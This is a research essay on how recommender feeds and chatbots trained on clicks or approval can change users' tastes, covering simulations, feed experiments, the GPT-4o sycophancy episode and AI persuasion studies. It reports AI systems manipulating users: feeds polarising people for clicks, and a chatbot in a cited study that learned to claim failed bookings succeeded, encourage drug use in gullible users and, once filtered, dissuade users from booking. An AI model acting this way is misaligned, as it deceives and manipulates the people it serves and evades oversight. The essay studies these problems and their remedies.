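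In the paper that describes Alice's diet, Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a simple case with two possible tastes and a one-way change between them. If the system can score more per step in the long run after the change than it ever could without it, then causing the change is optimal over a long enough horizon, however many points the system loses at first. In one of their examples, a system can expose a man, Bob, to conspiracy theories. He hates the first one and gives it −100 points, but it turns him into a believer who gives each later one 100 points. From the third step onwards, the system's total is higher if it has turned him into a believer.

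### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish between learnable and exploited user tampering, because a system may never learn to act on an incentive. Tampering is learnable if a system could earn more reward by affecting a user's interests. A system exploits tampering if its recommendations differ from those the same training would have produced if items had no effect on later tastes. Ruth's two-step feed exploits tampering because it shows her the niche item first, when it would have shown her neutral items if they did not affect her later tastes.

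Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether training produces such strategies by simulating a political feed that makes 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. In the simulation, every story from the opposing side made partisans more likely to click stories from their own. This assumption was inspired by research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can polarise social media users. They then trained the recommender with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates how much future reward each action leads to.

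One simulated user began by clicking 40% of left-wing stories and 10% of the others. The trained feed used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify her political side. In the second quarter it mostly showed her right-wing stories, which she rarely clicked but which made her more likely to click left-wing ones. In the second half it showed her left-wing stories and got those extra clicks. It did the reverse to right-wing users. Centrists didn't polarise in the simulation, and the feed gave them what they already liked. The feed used the same strategy on four users who had not been part of its training.

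The researchers built the polarisation into the simulation, so the result is not evidence that real users react this way, but it does show that an ordinary training method will find and use such a weakness if there is one. A much simpler feed, which picked its first ten items at random and then stayed with the most-clicked source, performed about as well. A company might therefore lose little by avoiding tampering, but it would have to do so deliberately, because repeated training runs kept producing the polarising strategy.

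### Whose taste should count

If adding up clicks is the wrong objective, developers need another way to value what the feed does. They could judge each item by Ruth's taste when she sees it, her taste at the start, or her taste at the end. Which of the two plans is better depends on which standard they use.

| Plan | By her taste at each moment | By her original taste | By her final taste |
|---|---|---|---|
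| Neutral twice | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Niche first, then the best item | 1.10 | 0.85 | 1.35 |

The final-taste figure for the niche plan is the highest because, if Ruth's tastes change, she also values the first item more in hindsight. Half the time she values both niche items at 0.9, for a total of 1.8, and otherwise the plan is worth 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, so the average is 1.35. By this standard, even a one-step system would show her the niche item, since its expected value is 0.65 once the possible change is included. Using people's final views is attractive because people often judge better in hindsight, but here the system can change the tastes Ruth judges by. Asking people to rate a chatbot's answer after they have read it raises a similar problem.

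If the system judges results by the user's original taste, it can't alter the standard, but it can have a reason to stop the user from changing. Carroll and colleagues point out that if Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system learns his taste, its best plan is to keep him a believer and pull him back if he starts to lose interest. They call this reward lock-in. Updating the record of his taste from time to time may not help, because a believer will say he wants more of the same.

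Optimising for a person's original preferences can also lead a system to change that person. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. In Carroll and colleagues' version, his AI assistant can motivate him to become a poet, but he hates it once he is one. An assistant that optimises for his initial ambition will push him to become a poet and then keep him one, however miserable he becomes.

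Developers might instead pick one privileged standard, such as what Ruth would want if she were well informed and free of bias, but somebody would have to decide what that is. Carroll and colleagues also consider a cautious rule that avoids this choice. The system may act only if the result is at least as good as having no system, judged by every taste the person could come to have. If Ruth would otherwise read neutral items, the niche plan is worse by her original taste, so the feed has to leave her as she was. For Bob, the system must do nothing. This rule protects people well, but it also rules out much useful advice.

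### Shortening the horizon

A simpler remedy is to train the system to maximise only the chance of the next click. This works in Ruth's example, because the system then gains nothing by showing her the niche item. But it fails with clickbait, because a misleading headline earns a click today and makes her trust the feed less tomorrow. A system trained only on the next click keeps choosing such headlines, while one with a longer horizon can learn to stop. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Developers who shorten the horizon to prevent slow manipulation may therefore get more immediate manipulation, such as clickbait.

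A system trained on a short horizon can also act on a longer one. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive hidden when the learner doesn't act on it. They built a small game to test whether an incentive stays hidden. At each step, a learner either cooperates or defects. Defecting earns half a point more now, and cooperating earns a full point more at the next step. A learner trained only on its immediate reward should defect every time, and ordinary learners did.

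The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. A learner that happens to cooperate benefits from its own earlier cooperation, scores well and gets copied. With large populations, the supposedly short-sighted learners often ended up cooperating, even though the researchers hadn't changed the reward. A company could plausibly do the same thing by training each version of its feed on the next click and then keeping the version with the most clicks over a month.

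In three of five runs without selection, a Q-learner that gave future rewards no weight still cooperated 80–90% of the time. It tended to repeat its actions, so it often cooperated right after cooperating, which made cooperation look better than it was.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news feed whose users became more interested in whatever they saw and came back more often if they liked it. Adding population-based training improved the feed's predictions sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, and after a few hundred steps usually only one type was left. A feed can thus improve its predictions by driving away people who are hard to predict, without changing anyone's interests. The extra drift appeared only in systems with better than 60% accuracy, which suggests that a weak system may look safe only because it isn't accurate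 enough yet.

Their proposed fix was to rotate the learners among separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions. This mostly worked in the game but not in the simulated feed.

*MONA* (2025) describes a compromise between long and short horizons. The system learns from its immediate reward plus a score from an overseer, who estimates how much each action improves future prospects. An overseer could approve a dull introductory article because it will help Ruth understand the next one, but her clicks on the next one would never add to the system's reward for recommending the first. This removes the system's incentive to control what happens later, but not its incentive to influence the overseer's approval. An overseer who approved whatever raised next month's clicks would also bring the original problem back.

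### Penalising shifts away from a baseline

Another approach lets the system keep optimising over the long term but penalises it for changing users' preferences. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, suggest that developers forecast these changes before releasing a feed. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose, infer the preferences behind those choices, and use the model to simulate how those preferences would develop under the new feed.

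The developers then need a baseline to compare this with. One option is users' initial tastes. Another is the tastes they would develop if the feed picked items at random, which the researchers call natural shifts. The penalised system still earns reward for engagement, but also for choosing items that users would have valued with their initial tastes and with the tastes a random feed would have produced.

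The researchers tested this on 1,000 simulated users, whose choices became more predictable if their tastes shifted in certain ways. The scores below are totals over a session.

| Recommender | Engagement with current tastes | Value by initial tastes | Value by natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

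Without a penalty, the long-horizon system got the most engagement by steering users towards one kind of taste, and what it showed them had negative value by their initial standards. The penalised system left users' tastes much closer to where they had been. It was trained to raise the measures it did well on, so the engagement it lost is more informative than those scores. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but it is about 30%, which a company that sells advertising might not accept.

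Those figures assume that the developers know exactly how users' tastes change. A model learned from past behaviour still ranked the penalised system first, but it gave an unpenalised system a total score of 7.17 when the true score was 3.36. Real people are more complicated than these simulated ones, so forecasts about them would probably be less accurate.

Whether the penalty works also depends on its size. Suppose Ruth's feed adds an item's value by her original taste to its value by her current one, with equal weight. Over two steps, the niche plan scores 1.10 + 0.85 = 1.95 and the neutral plan scores 2.00, so the penalty is just large enough to make the neutral plan win. Over ten steps, changing her taste scores about 8.0 + 4.0 = 12.0 and leaving it alone scores 10.0, so the same penalty fails. The natural baseline would help little, because a feed that picked items at random would have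 a 92% chance of changing her taste before the tenth item.

Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, found a related problem in a mathematical model of opinions spreading through a network. Their recommender's objective rewards engagement and penalises both polarisation and moving opinions far from where they would otherwise have gone. The system is stable when the weights on these terms meet certain conditions, but it can become unstable if the weight on engagement is too large.

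*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes limiting influence at each step and also setting a total budget, so that many small pushes can't add up to a large one. The proposal is conceptual and still needs a baseline from which to measure influence. The paper also distinguishes short-term wants from goals, identity and values. Clicks mostly record short-term wants, so a penalty based on clicks could miss a change in something Ruth cares about more.

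### Rewarding only some of the effects

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) distinguishes two routes by which an item can earn clicks. A user, Ruth, may click because she likes the item, or the item may change her taste and lead to clicks later. A path-specific objective rewards the system only for the first route. To score an item, the developers simulate what follows, but with Ruth's taste kept as it would have been under some default, such as a neutral item.

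On this objective, showing the niche item first scores 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, because the simulation leaves her taste unchanged for the second step. The neutral plan scores 1.00, and it stays ahead over any horizon. But if a friend gets Ruth interested in robotics, the feed can start from her new taste and show her robotics stories. This avoids the lock-in that comes from judging everything by her original taste.

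Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot fetching an ice cream before it melts. The short path is worth 10 points and the long way round is worth 1, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary system pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. A system with a path-specific objective goes the long way, because its score is calculated as if the person were still standing there. If the person falls in by accident, this second system takes the short path.

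They tried the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news feed. The system was not supposed to try to change users' interests, but it could try to increase their loyalty, since a good service may reasonably earn repeat visits. Users' interests drifted less, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. The rotation method reduced drift at first but eventually increased it, because it made the feed more accurate and users in this simulation grew more interested in whatever they saw.

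Interests still drifted under the path-specific objective, and even under random recommendations. Removing an incentive to change people doesn't create an incentive to leave them as they are. If Ruth's initial chance of clicking a niche item were 0.55, the feed would show it to her because she would probably click it, and her taste would change as a side effect. The method is therefore safe only if the protected part of a person is stable, meaning that unintended influence on it is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues hypothesise that political beliefs might be fairly stable because they already withstand pressure from many sides.

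The method is also hard to apply outside a simulation. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't generally measure the effect the method needs, because nobody can show Ruth an item and also observe how she would have clicked if her taste had developed without it. Developers have to rely on a causal model of her mind, and somebody has to decide which parts of her mind are off limits.

### Blocking welcome learning

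Suppose the niche items are opera recordings instead of stories about robotics shares. Ruth usually skips them, but half the time a single recording gives her a love of opera. The probabilities are the same, so the two-step feed shows her opera first, and many people would be glad of it. A penalty based on her original taste would count this against the feed, and a path-specific objective would give it no credit. Carroll and colleagues observed in 2024 that the mathematical structure of such an example may not show whether the influence is good, because a different story with the same numbers can reverse people's judgement.

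Ruth's taste may not have changed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still finding out which films they like. If Ruth had never heard a good recording, her clicks would rise from 0.4 to 0.9 as she discovered a taste she already had, and a feed that penalised the rise would keep her from discovering it. We can't tell from clicks alone whether she discovered the taste or the feed created it.

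*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) makes a similar point about moral judgements, which people sometimes revise when asked again. An AI should follow a revision if it reflects careful thought, and perhaps ignore it if the person was tired or had stopped considering all the information. To tell which applies, developers have to know why the answer changed. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that a system tied to a fixed target fails to keep up when society changes, so ignoring all changes isn't a neutral choice either.

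Developers could let Ruth say which changes she welcomes, for instance by asking for an introduction to opera. That would help with changes she can foresee, but she can't request a taste she has never heard of. She could also protect herself by clicking less. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who gradually do this to stop a feed from shifting their opinions. If everyone else stays passive, a person who gradually clicks less limits the shift better than one who clicks at a fixed rate, but misses content they would have enjoyed.

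### How close real systems are to the models

Developers are still building feeds that optimise for longer-term results. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) trained a recommender on the total discounted reward from a whole session. It scored higher on every estimate of long-term value than systems trained only to predict individual choices, although these estimates came from past data and a model of user feedback, not a live test. The study shows that developers see a benefit in the kind of objective that rewards a system for changing users' tastes, but it doesn't show that this recommender changed anyone's tastes.

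Most evidence from real users concerns feedback loops, which can arise even if the system has no incentive to change its users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) used a large randomised experiment to study a temporary campaign that a platform ran for the public good. The campaign changed what people clicked, the recommender learned from those clicks, and the platform remained more engaging after the campaign ended. The recommender had prolonged a temporary change in behaviour, whether or not people's underlying tastes had changed.

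*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes a similar loop for language models, which learn people's beliefs from text and repeat them back to their users. In a large collection of real chats, the range of concepts in people's messages dropped suddenly after the release of new GPT versions and stayed lower. That fits the hypothesis, but people were not randomly assigned to versions, so the drop may also reflect a change in who was using the models or what they were using them for.

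## Training on clicks and approval

Real feeds and chatbots learn from the clicks, viewing time and ratings of real people, so only experiments with people can show how this training affects users. Most experiments on feeds have measured political attitudes, and the best-known work on chatbots has measured flattery. Both are relevant to whether these systems change what people want, though neither is quite the same as such a change.

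### How a feed turns predictions into an order

A social media feed usually predicts several kinds of response to each post, not just clicks, and combines the predictions into a score. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, describe Twitter's system as of April 2023. It predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. Twitter published the weights it used that spring. A like was worth 0.5 points and a reply 13.5, so part of the score was

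0.5 × *P*(like) + 13.5 × *P*(reply).

Suppose the software predicts a 10% chance that Ruth will like a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance that she will reply to it. For an angry post about taxes, it predicts a 4% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply. The photo scores (0.10 × 0.5) + (0.01 × 13.5) = 0.185 and the angry post scores (0.04 × 0.5) + (0.05 × 13.5) = 0.695, so the angry post appears first. The formula gives a reply the same weight whether Ruth is thanking the author or scolding them.

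Twitter did subtract points for predicted complaints, including 74 for a request to see less of something. If there were a 0.5% chance that Ruth would make that request about the angry post, its score would drop by 0.37 and still be higher than the photo's.

### Facebook's emotion experiment

In 2014 Adam Kramer, a data scientist at Facebook, and two academics published an experiment on 689,003 users. For a week in January 2012, Facebook had removed some of the positive posts from some users' feeds and some of the negative posts from others'. People who saw fewer positive posts then wrote slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones. People who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite. Kramer put the effect at about one emotional word in every thousand. Even that may overstate the effect on mood, because someone might hold back a joke after reading a friend's bad news without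 feeling any sadder.

The effect was tiny, but the experiment caused an uproar because nobody had told the users about it. The researchers treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent, although the policy didn't list research as a use of data until a few months after the experiment. Cornell University, where one of the academics worked, decided that its review board didn't need to review the experiment because Facebook had run it. The American rules on consent that followed the scandals of the 1970s mainly covered federally funded research, so they didn't bind a private company. The journal later printed a statement of concern about the lack of consent and of any way to opt out.

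People who accept that a company has to arrange their feed haven't agreed to let it try to make them gloomier. Defenders of Facebook's experiment pointed out that the company constantly changed its feed to see how users would react, and that the outrage would only lead companies to stop publishing their results. That may be true, but it is more a reason to worry about routine product tests than to excuse this experiment.

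### What people click and what they say they want

A feed ranked by engagement might be full of angry posts only because users follow angry people. To separate the algorithm's effect from the effect of whom users follow, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for each user, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in a random order.

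The researchers reported each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers ordinarily vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (0.47), more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24) and stronger partisanship (0.24). They also left readers feeling somewhat worse about their political opponents (0.17).

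Users liked the algorithm's selection very slightly better than the chronological feed overall (0.06), but they liked the political tweets it picked less than those in the chronological feed (0.18). Yet Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm got people to spend more time on the site, so people evidently spend time on political tweets that they would rather not see.

One remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted each user's twenty or so tweets this way, the top ten were less angry and less hostile. But nearly all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Ranking this way would therefore make feeds more pleasant but not necessarily fairer. A platform would have far more tweets to choose from, though, and might find some civil ones from the other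 side.

### Changing the feed during an election

Milli and colleagues measured reactions to single tweets at one moment, not whether a feed changes lasting attitudes. The largest attempt to measure that began with the 2020 US election. Academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and this time the participants consented. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved some users to a chronological feed for three months and compared them with users who kept the algorithmic feed. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform.

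People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends. Yet the researchers found no significant change in political knowledge, opinions on issues, or affective polarisation (how much people dislike supporters of the other party). Two companion experiments also changed Facebook feeds. One reduced posts from like-minded sources and the other removed reshared posts. Neither changed political attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with Andrew Guess.

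In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Facebook had introduced emergency measures around the election that reduced untrustworthy news in its ordinary feed. The experiment therefore compared a chronological feed with an algorithm that showed less untrustworthy news than usual, and the usual algorithm might have done worse.

### Re-ranking hostile posts

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only how much hostile or antidemocratic political content people saw, whereas a chronological feed changes many things at once. In the summer of 2024, they recruited 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter), who installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support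 for political violence, and marked posts with at least four. After three days with unchanged feeds, the extension either moved marked posts far down the feed or added more of them for a week. Control groups kept their normal feeds.

People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than their control group, while people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The estimates are imprecise, and the warming could plausibly have been anything from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees, but it is reassuring that the two effects are opposite and about the same size. Surveys inside the feed also found about 5 points less anger, on a 100-point scale, in people who saw fewer hostile posts, but that difference had disappeared by the survey after the experiment.

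About three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience. They had agreed to be in an experiment, but a company could evidently make the same change without most users noticing. The experiment doesn't show how much X's own algorithm polarises people, because the researchers tested a particular kind of post, not the algorithm.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

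Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the algorithm itself. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either X's algorithmic one or its chronological one. About a quarter had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off. The figures below are percentage-point differences between users who switched feeds and similar users who kept their original feed.

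| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects in the table of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. The algorithm showed people more conservative posts and fewer from traditional news organisations. It also led them to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. Someone who leaves an algorithmic feed may therefore still see posts from accounts it led them to follow. This could explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect when they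 too switched an algorithm off.

Another possible explanation is that people on the chronological feed respond differently, since most of them had presumably chosen it over X's default, the algorithmic feed. Neither switch affected party loyalty or affective polarisation. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues can change within weeks, whereas political identities may take much longer.

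### A six-month test on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer experiment, from September 2024 to February 2025. Their browser extension gave 9,386 people either their normal Facebook, Reddit and X feeds or one of five alternatives. One alternative moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up and insulting ones down, and another added news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum.

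Together, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own. The researchers compare this to undoing two and a half years of rising polarisation in America, but the change is too small to notice in an individual. They found no effect on wellbeing, empathy for the other side, news knowledge or support for political violence.

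With the new feeds, people spent about 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but about 19 seconds more on X. So a company could make its feed less divisive without losing much business, and X's existing ranking may not have been the best one for X. But participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, so people may not enjoy a less divisive feed as much.

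### Why a feed can change without changing minds

A chronological feed can have effects that cancel out. If Ruth sees less abuse but more dubious political news, her opinion of the other party may not change. Piccardi and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only hostile posts. Ruth's family, job and television also influence her, and in the weeks before a presidential election she has probably made up her mind. Everyone else in these experiments kept their ordinary feeds, so her friends went on writing and sharing posts that the algorithm had rewarded.

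The results don't support multiplying a small one-week effect to estimate the effect over a longer period. At 2.1 degrees a week, people would warm to the other party by more than 50 degrees in six months. Stray and colleagues found nothing close to that, although they used different rankings and couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Effects may level off once people get used to a new feed.

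But over years, feeds could also have effects that no test of this kind can detect. If angry posts get more attention, politicians and journalists learn to write them, and then even the chronological feed fills up with anger. Random assignment can't reveal this, because the change affects both groups. An experiment on adults also can't show how a feed affects someone who has had one since the age of thirteen. The results so far are evidence against the idea that a feed can quickly remake an ordinary adult's politics, but they are much weaker evidence about whether feeds have slowly changed politics for everyone, or changed what people enjoy.

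### How a thumbs-up enters training

Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, which give developers a more direct signal of approval than feeds do. Developers can train a second model to predict which answers users will like and use its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning. They can also train the chatbot directly on the ratings. Older methods needed someone to compare two answers to the same question, but newer ones can use ratings of single answers, and a user normally sees only one.

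Developers usually combine user approval with other signals, such as whether an answer is correct, so what a model learns depends heavily on the weight each signal gets. Suppose Ruth asks whether to put all her savings in a risky fund. An honest answer scores 0.9 for quality and has a 50% chance of a thumbs-up. A flattering answer scores 0.6 for quality and has an 80% chance. If quality and approval count equally, both answers score 1.4 on average. If the developers raise the weight on approval even slightly, training will favour the flattering answer.

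### Training on users who can be exploited

For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small language model from Meta that already had safety training and trained it further on the approval of simulated users. Other language models played the users. In one setting, users talked about their problems as if to a therapist. In another, they asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the users couldn't see.

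Within a few rounds of training, the model had learned to tell users that a failed booking had gone through, because they disliked hearing about errors. It also learned to encourage drug use in users who wanted encouragement. These conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so a short horizon did not prevent the behaviour, although it removes the incentive to change people slowly.

Not everyone is likely to reward such answers, so the researchers made most of the therapy users sensible and a few gullible. When only 2% were gullible, the model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and nearly everyone else good advice.

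Suppose 2% of users are gullible, and they approve of encouragement 90% of the time and of honest advice 30% of the time. Other users approve of encouragement 10% of the time and of honest advice 80% of the time. Giving everyone honest advice earns approval in 79.0% of conversations, and encouraging everyone earns it in 11.6%. Encouraging only the gullible users and giving everyone else honest advice earns it in 80.2%. The gain over honest advice for everyone is only 1.2 percentage points, but training a system to maximise approval would still push it towards encouraging the gullible users.

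The problem is hard to catch because a model that behaves well with 98% of users will look fine on average. The therapy model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The usual remedies didn't work very well. Adding ordinary safety examples, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour, though it improved the test scores. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the model being trained then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

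Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made some simulated users gullible, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward such answers. It does show that an ordinary training method will teach a chatbot to identify such people if they exist and their messages contain some clue to who they are, and a chatbot that remembers its users has many such clues.

### The GPT-4o update

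On Friday 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong and changed the system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

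OpenAI's update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes, including some to memory. Each change had looked good by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company published no test of the ratings alone, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy they caused. In an earlier statement, quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback".

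According to OpenAI, the model did well in automated tests before release, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, while people in a small user trial seemed to like it. OpenAI went with the users' verdict and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision. User approval had influenced the product twice, as a reward during training and as a reason to release it. Taking thumbs ratings out of training wouldn't remove the second influence. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy in future and to treat it as grounds for blocking a release.

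### What flattery does to people's judgement

GPT-4o was an extreme case, but milder flattery was common. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on requests for personal advice and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one exchange reported by The Decoder, someone had left rubbish hanging from a tree in a park with no bins. The top reply on Reddit explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

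The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 Reddit posts by people who, according to other users, had behaved badly. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time. This is weaker evidence of a bias towards the user than the comparison with human advice, because the correct answer was always that the poster had behaved badly, and a model answering at random would have sided with the poster about half the time.

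These tests ran between March and August 2025, according to the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). The newest model tested was GPT-5. Companies have since replaced these products, and current models may flatter people less or more than the percentages indicate. The effects on people depend less on the date, because the researchers controlled how much the model agreed with participants in those experiments.

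In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight exchanges. The model had hidden instructions to treat the person's behaviour as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more in the right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends, than people who talked to the critical version. The other two experiments, with 1,605 people, used written scenarios and found larger effects. Participants in those experiments also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 50% of those who had read a flattering reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

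People still preferred the flattering AI. In the live chats, they rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it 8–9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Many called it objective or fair. In one of the scenario experiments, the researchers told some participants that the reply was from a person and others that it was from an AI. Those told it was from an AI trusted it less, but the flattery affected their judgement just as much.

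The experiments compared a model that always took the user's side with one that always took the other side. They had no neutral adviser, so part of the difference may come from the critical model making people feel unduly guilty. They also measured only people's intentions straight after one conversation, not whether they later apologised.

### Whether approval excuses the influence

Enjoying a piece of advice doesn't tell someone whether it is true, whereas enjoying a soup tells a diner the main thing there is to know about it. A company that says it only gives people what they like, as a good restaurant does, overlooks this difference. A thumbs-up is useful to developers because people tend to approve of good answers, but that connection weakens once developers train a model to produce approval by any means.

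In several of these cases, people also didn't know what they were approving of. The simulated customers were happy because they thought they had a ticket. The people who praised the flattering adviser for its fairness didn't know that it would have agreed with them whatever they had done. With feeds, there may be no approval at all, since Twitter's users stopped to look at political tweets they said they didn't want. Users also tend to rate highly chats in which they hand over their judgement, so high ratings alone don't show that a chatbot isn't manipulative.

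Not all pleasing answers are manipulative. If Ruth has had a terrible day and asks for sympathy, a chatbot that supplies it is doing what she asked, and she knows not to treat the answer as a verdict. It would be different if she asked whether she had been unfair to her brother and got sympathy presented as an assessment. Christman's test for desires can be adapted to distinguish these cases by asking whether Ruth would still approve of the answer if she knew how training had selected it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people might stop liking flattery once they recognised it, as they would with an insincere friend. Their experiments didn't test this, because telling people that an answer comes from an AI doesn't tell them that its training rewarded agreement.

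On Klenk's account, the fault lies with whoever selects the answers. A developer who keeps the answers that get the most approval, without checking whether they give people good reasons, is indifferent in Klenk's sense even if every user is delighted. By that standard, OpenAI was careless about the update when it overruled its testers, but it withdrew the model even though users had liked it in trials, which suggests that it wasn't wholly indifferent.

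## Changing minds by conversation

A chatbot that flatters Ruth mostly makes her surer of what she already thinks. A chatbot can also try to persuade her of a view she doesn't hold, and researchers have studied this in experiments with more than 100,000 people. Most of the experiments are about politics, and most follow the same design. A participant rates their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchanges up to ten rounds of messages with a language model instructed to argue for one side, and then rates the statement again. A control group has no conversation or chats about something unrelated. If the participants who talked with the model end up 10 points closer to its side than the control group, the effect is 10 points.

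Suppose Ruth opposes new nuclear power stations because they cost too much. A one-page leaflet in favour of them might discuss only climate change, which doesn't address her objection. A chatbot can reply with several hundred words about building costs in about a second, and then answer whatever she says next.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how much more persuasive a conversation with an AI model is than a written message. Their three experiments, later published in *Science*, involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A month later, 36–42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained.

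### What makes a model persuasive

Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for a model's initial training was associated with about 1.6 more points. Later training could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers assumed to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had trained the newer one differently.

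The researchers also built a system to persuade people. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one predicted to move the person's opinion most. This resembles training on thumbs-up ratings, but the aim is to change the user's opinion instead of pleasing them. The method raised the effect of one small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points.

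The models' persuasiveness also depended on their instructions. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, while those told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Two techniques borrowed from human campaigners worked less well than simply telling models to be persuasive: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, which draws out people's experiences.

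Replies in the more persuasive conditions tended to contain more checkable claims. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation between conditions. This doesn't prove that the claims caused the persuasion, since an instruction to use facts may change a reply in other ways, such as making it sound more confident.

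### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web access check 466,769 claims made by AI models. It rated 81% of them as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But instructing the models to use facts made some of the most persuasive ones less accurate. With that instruction, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% with the other instructions.

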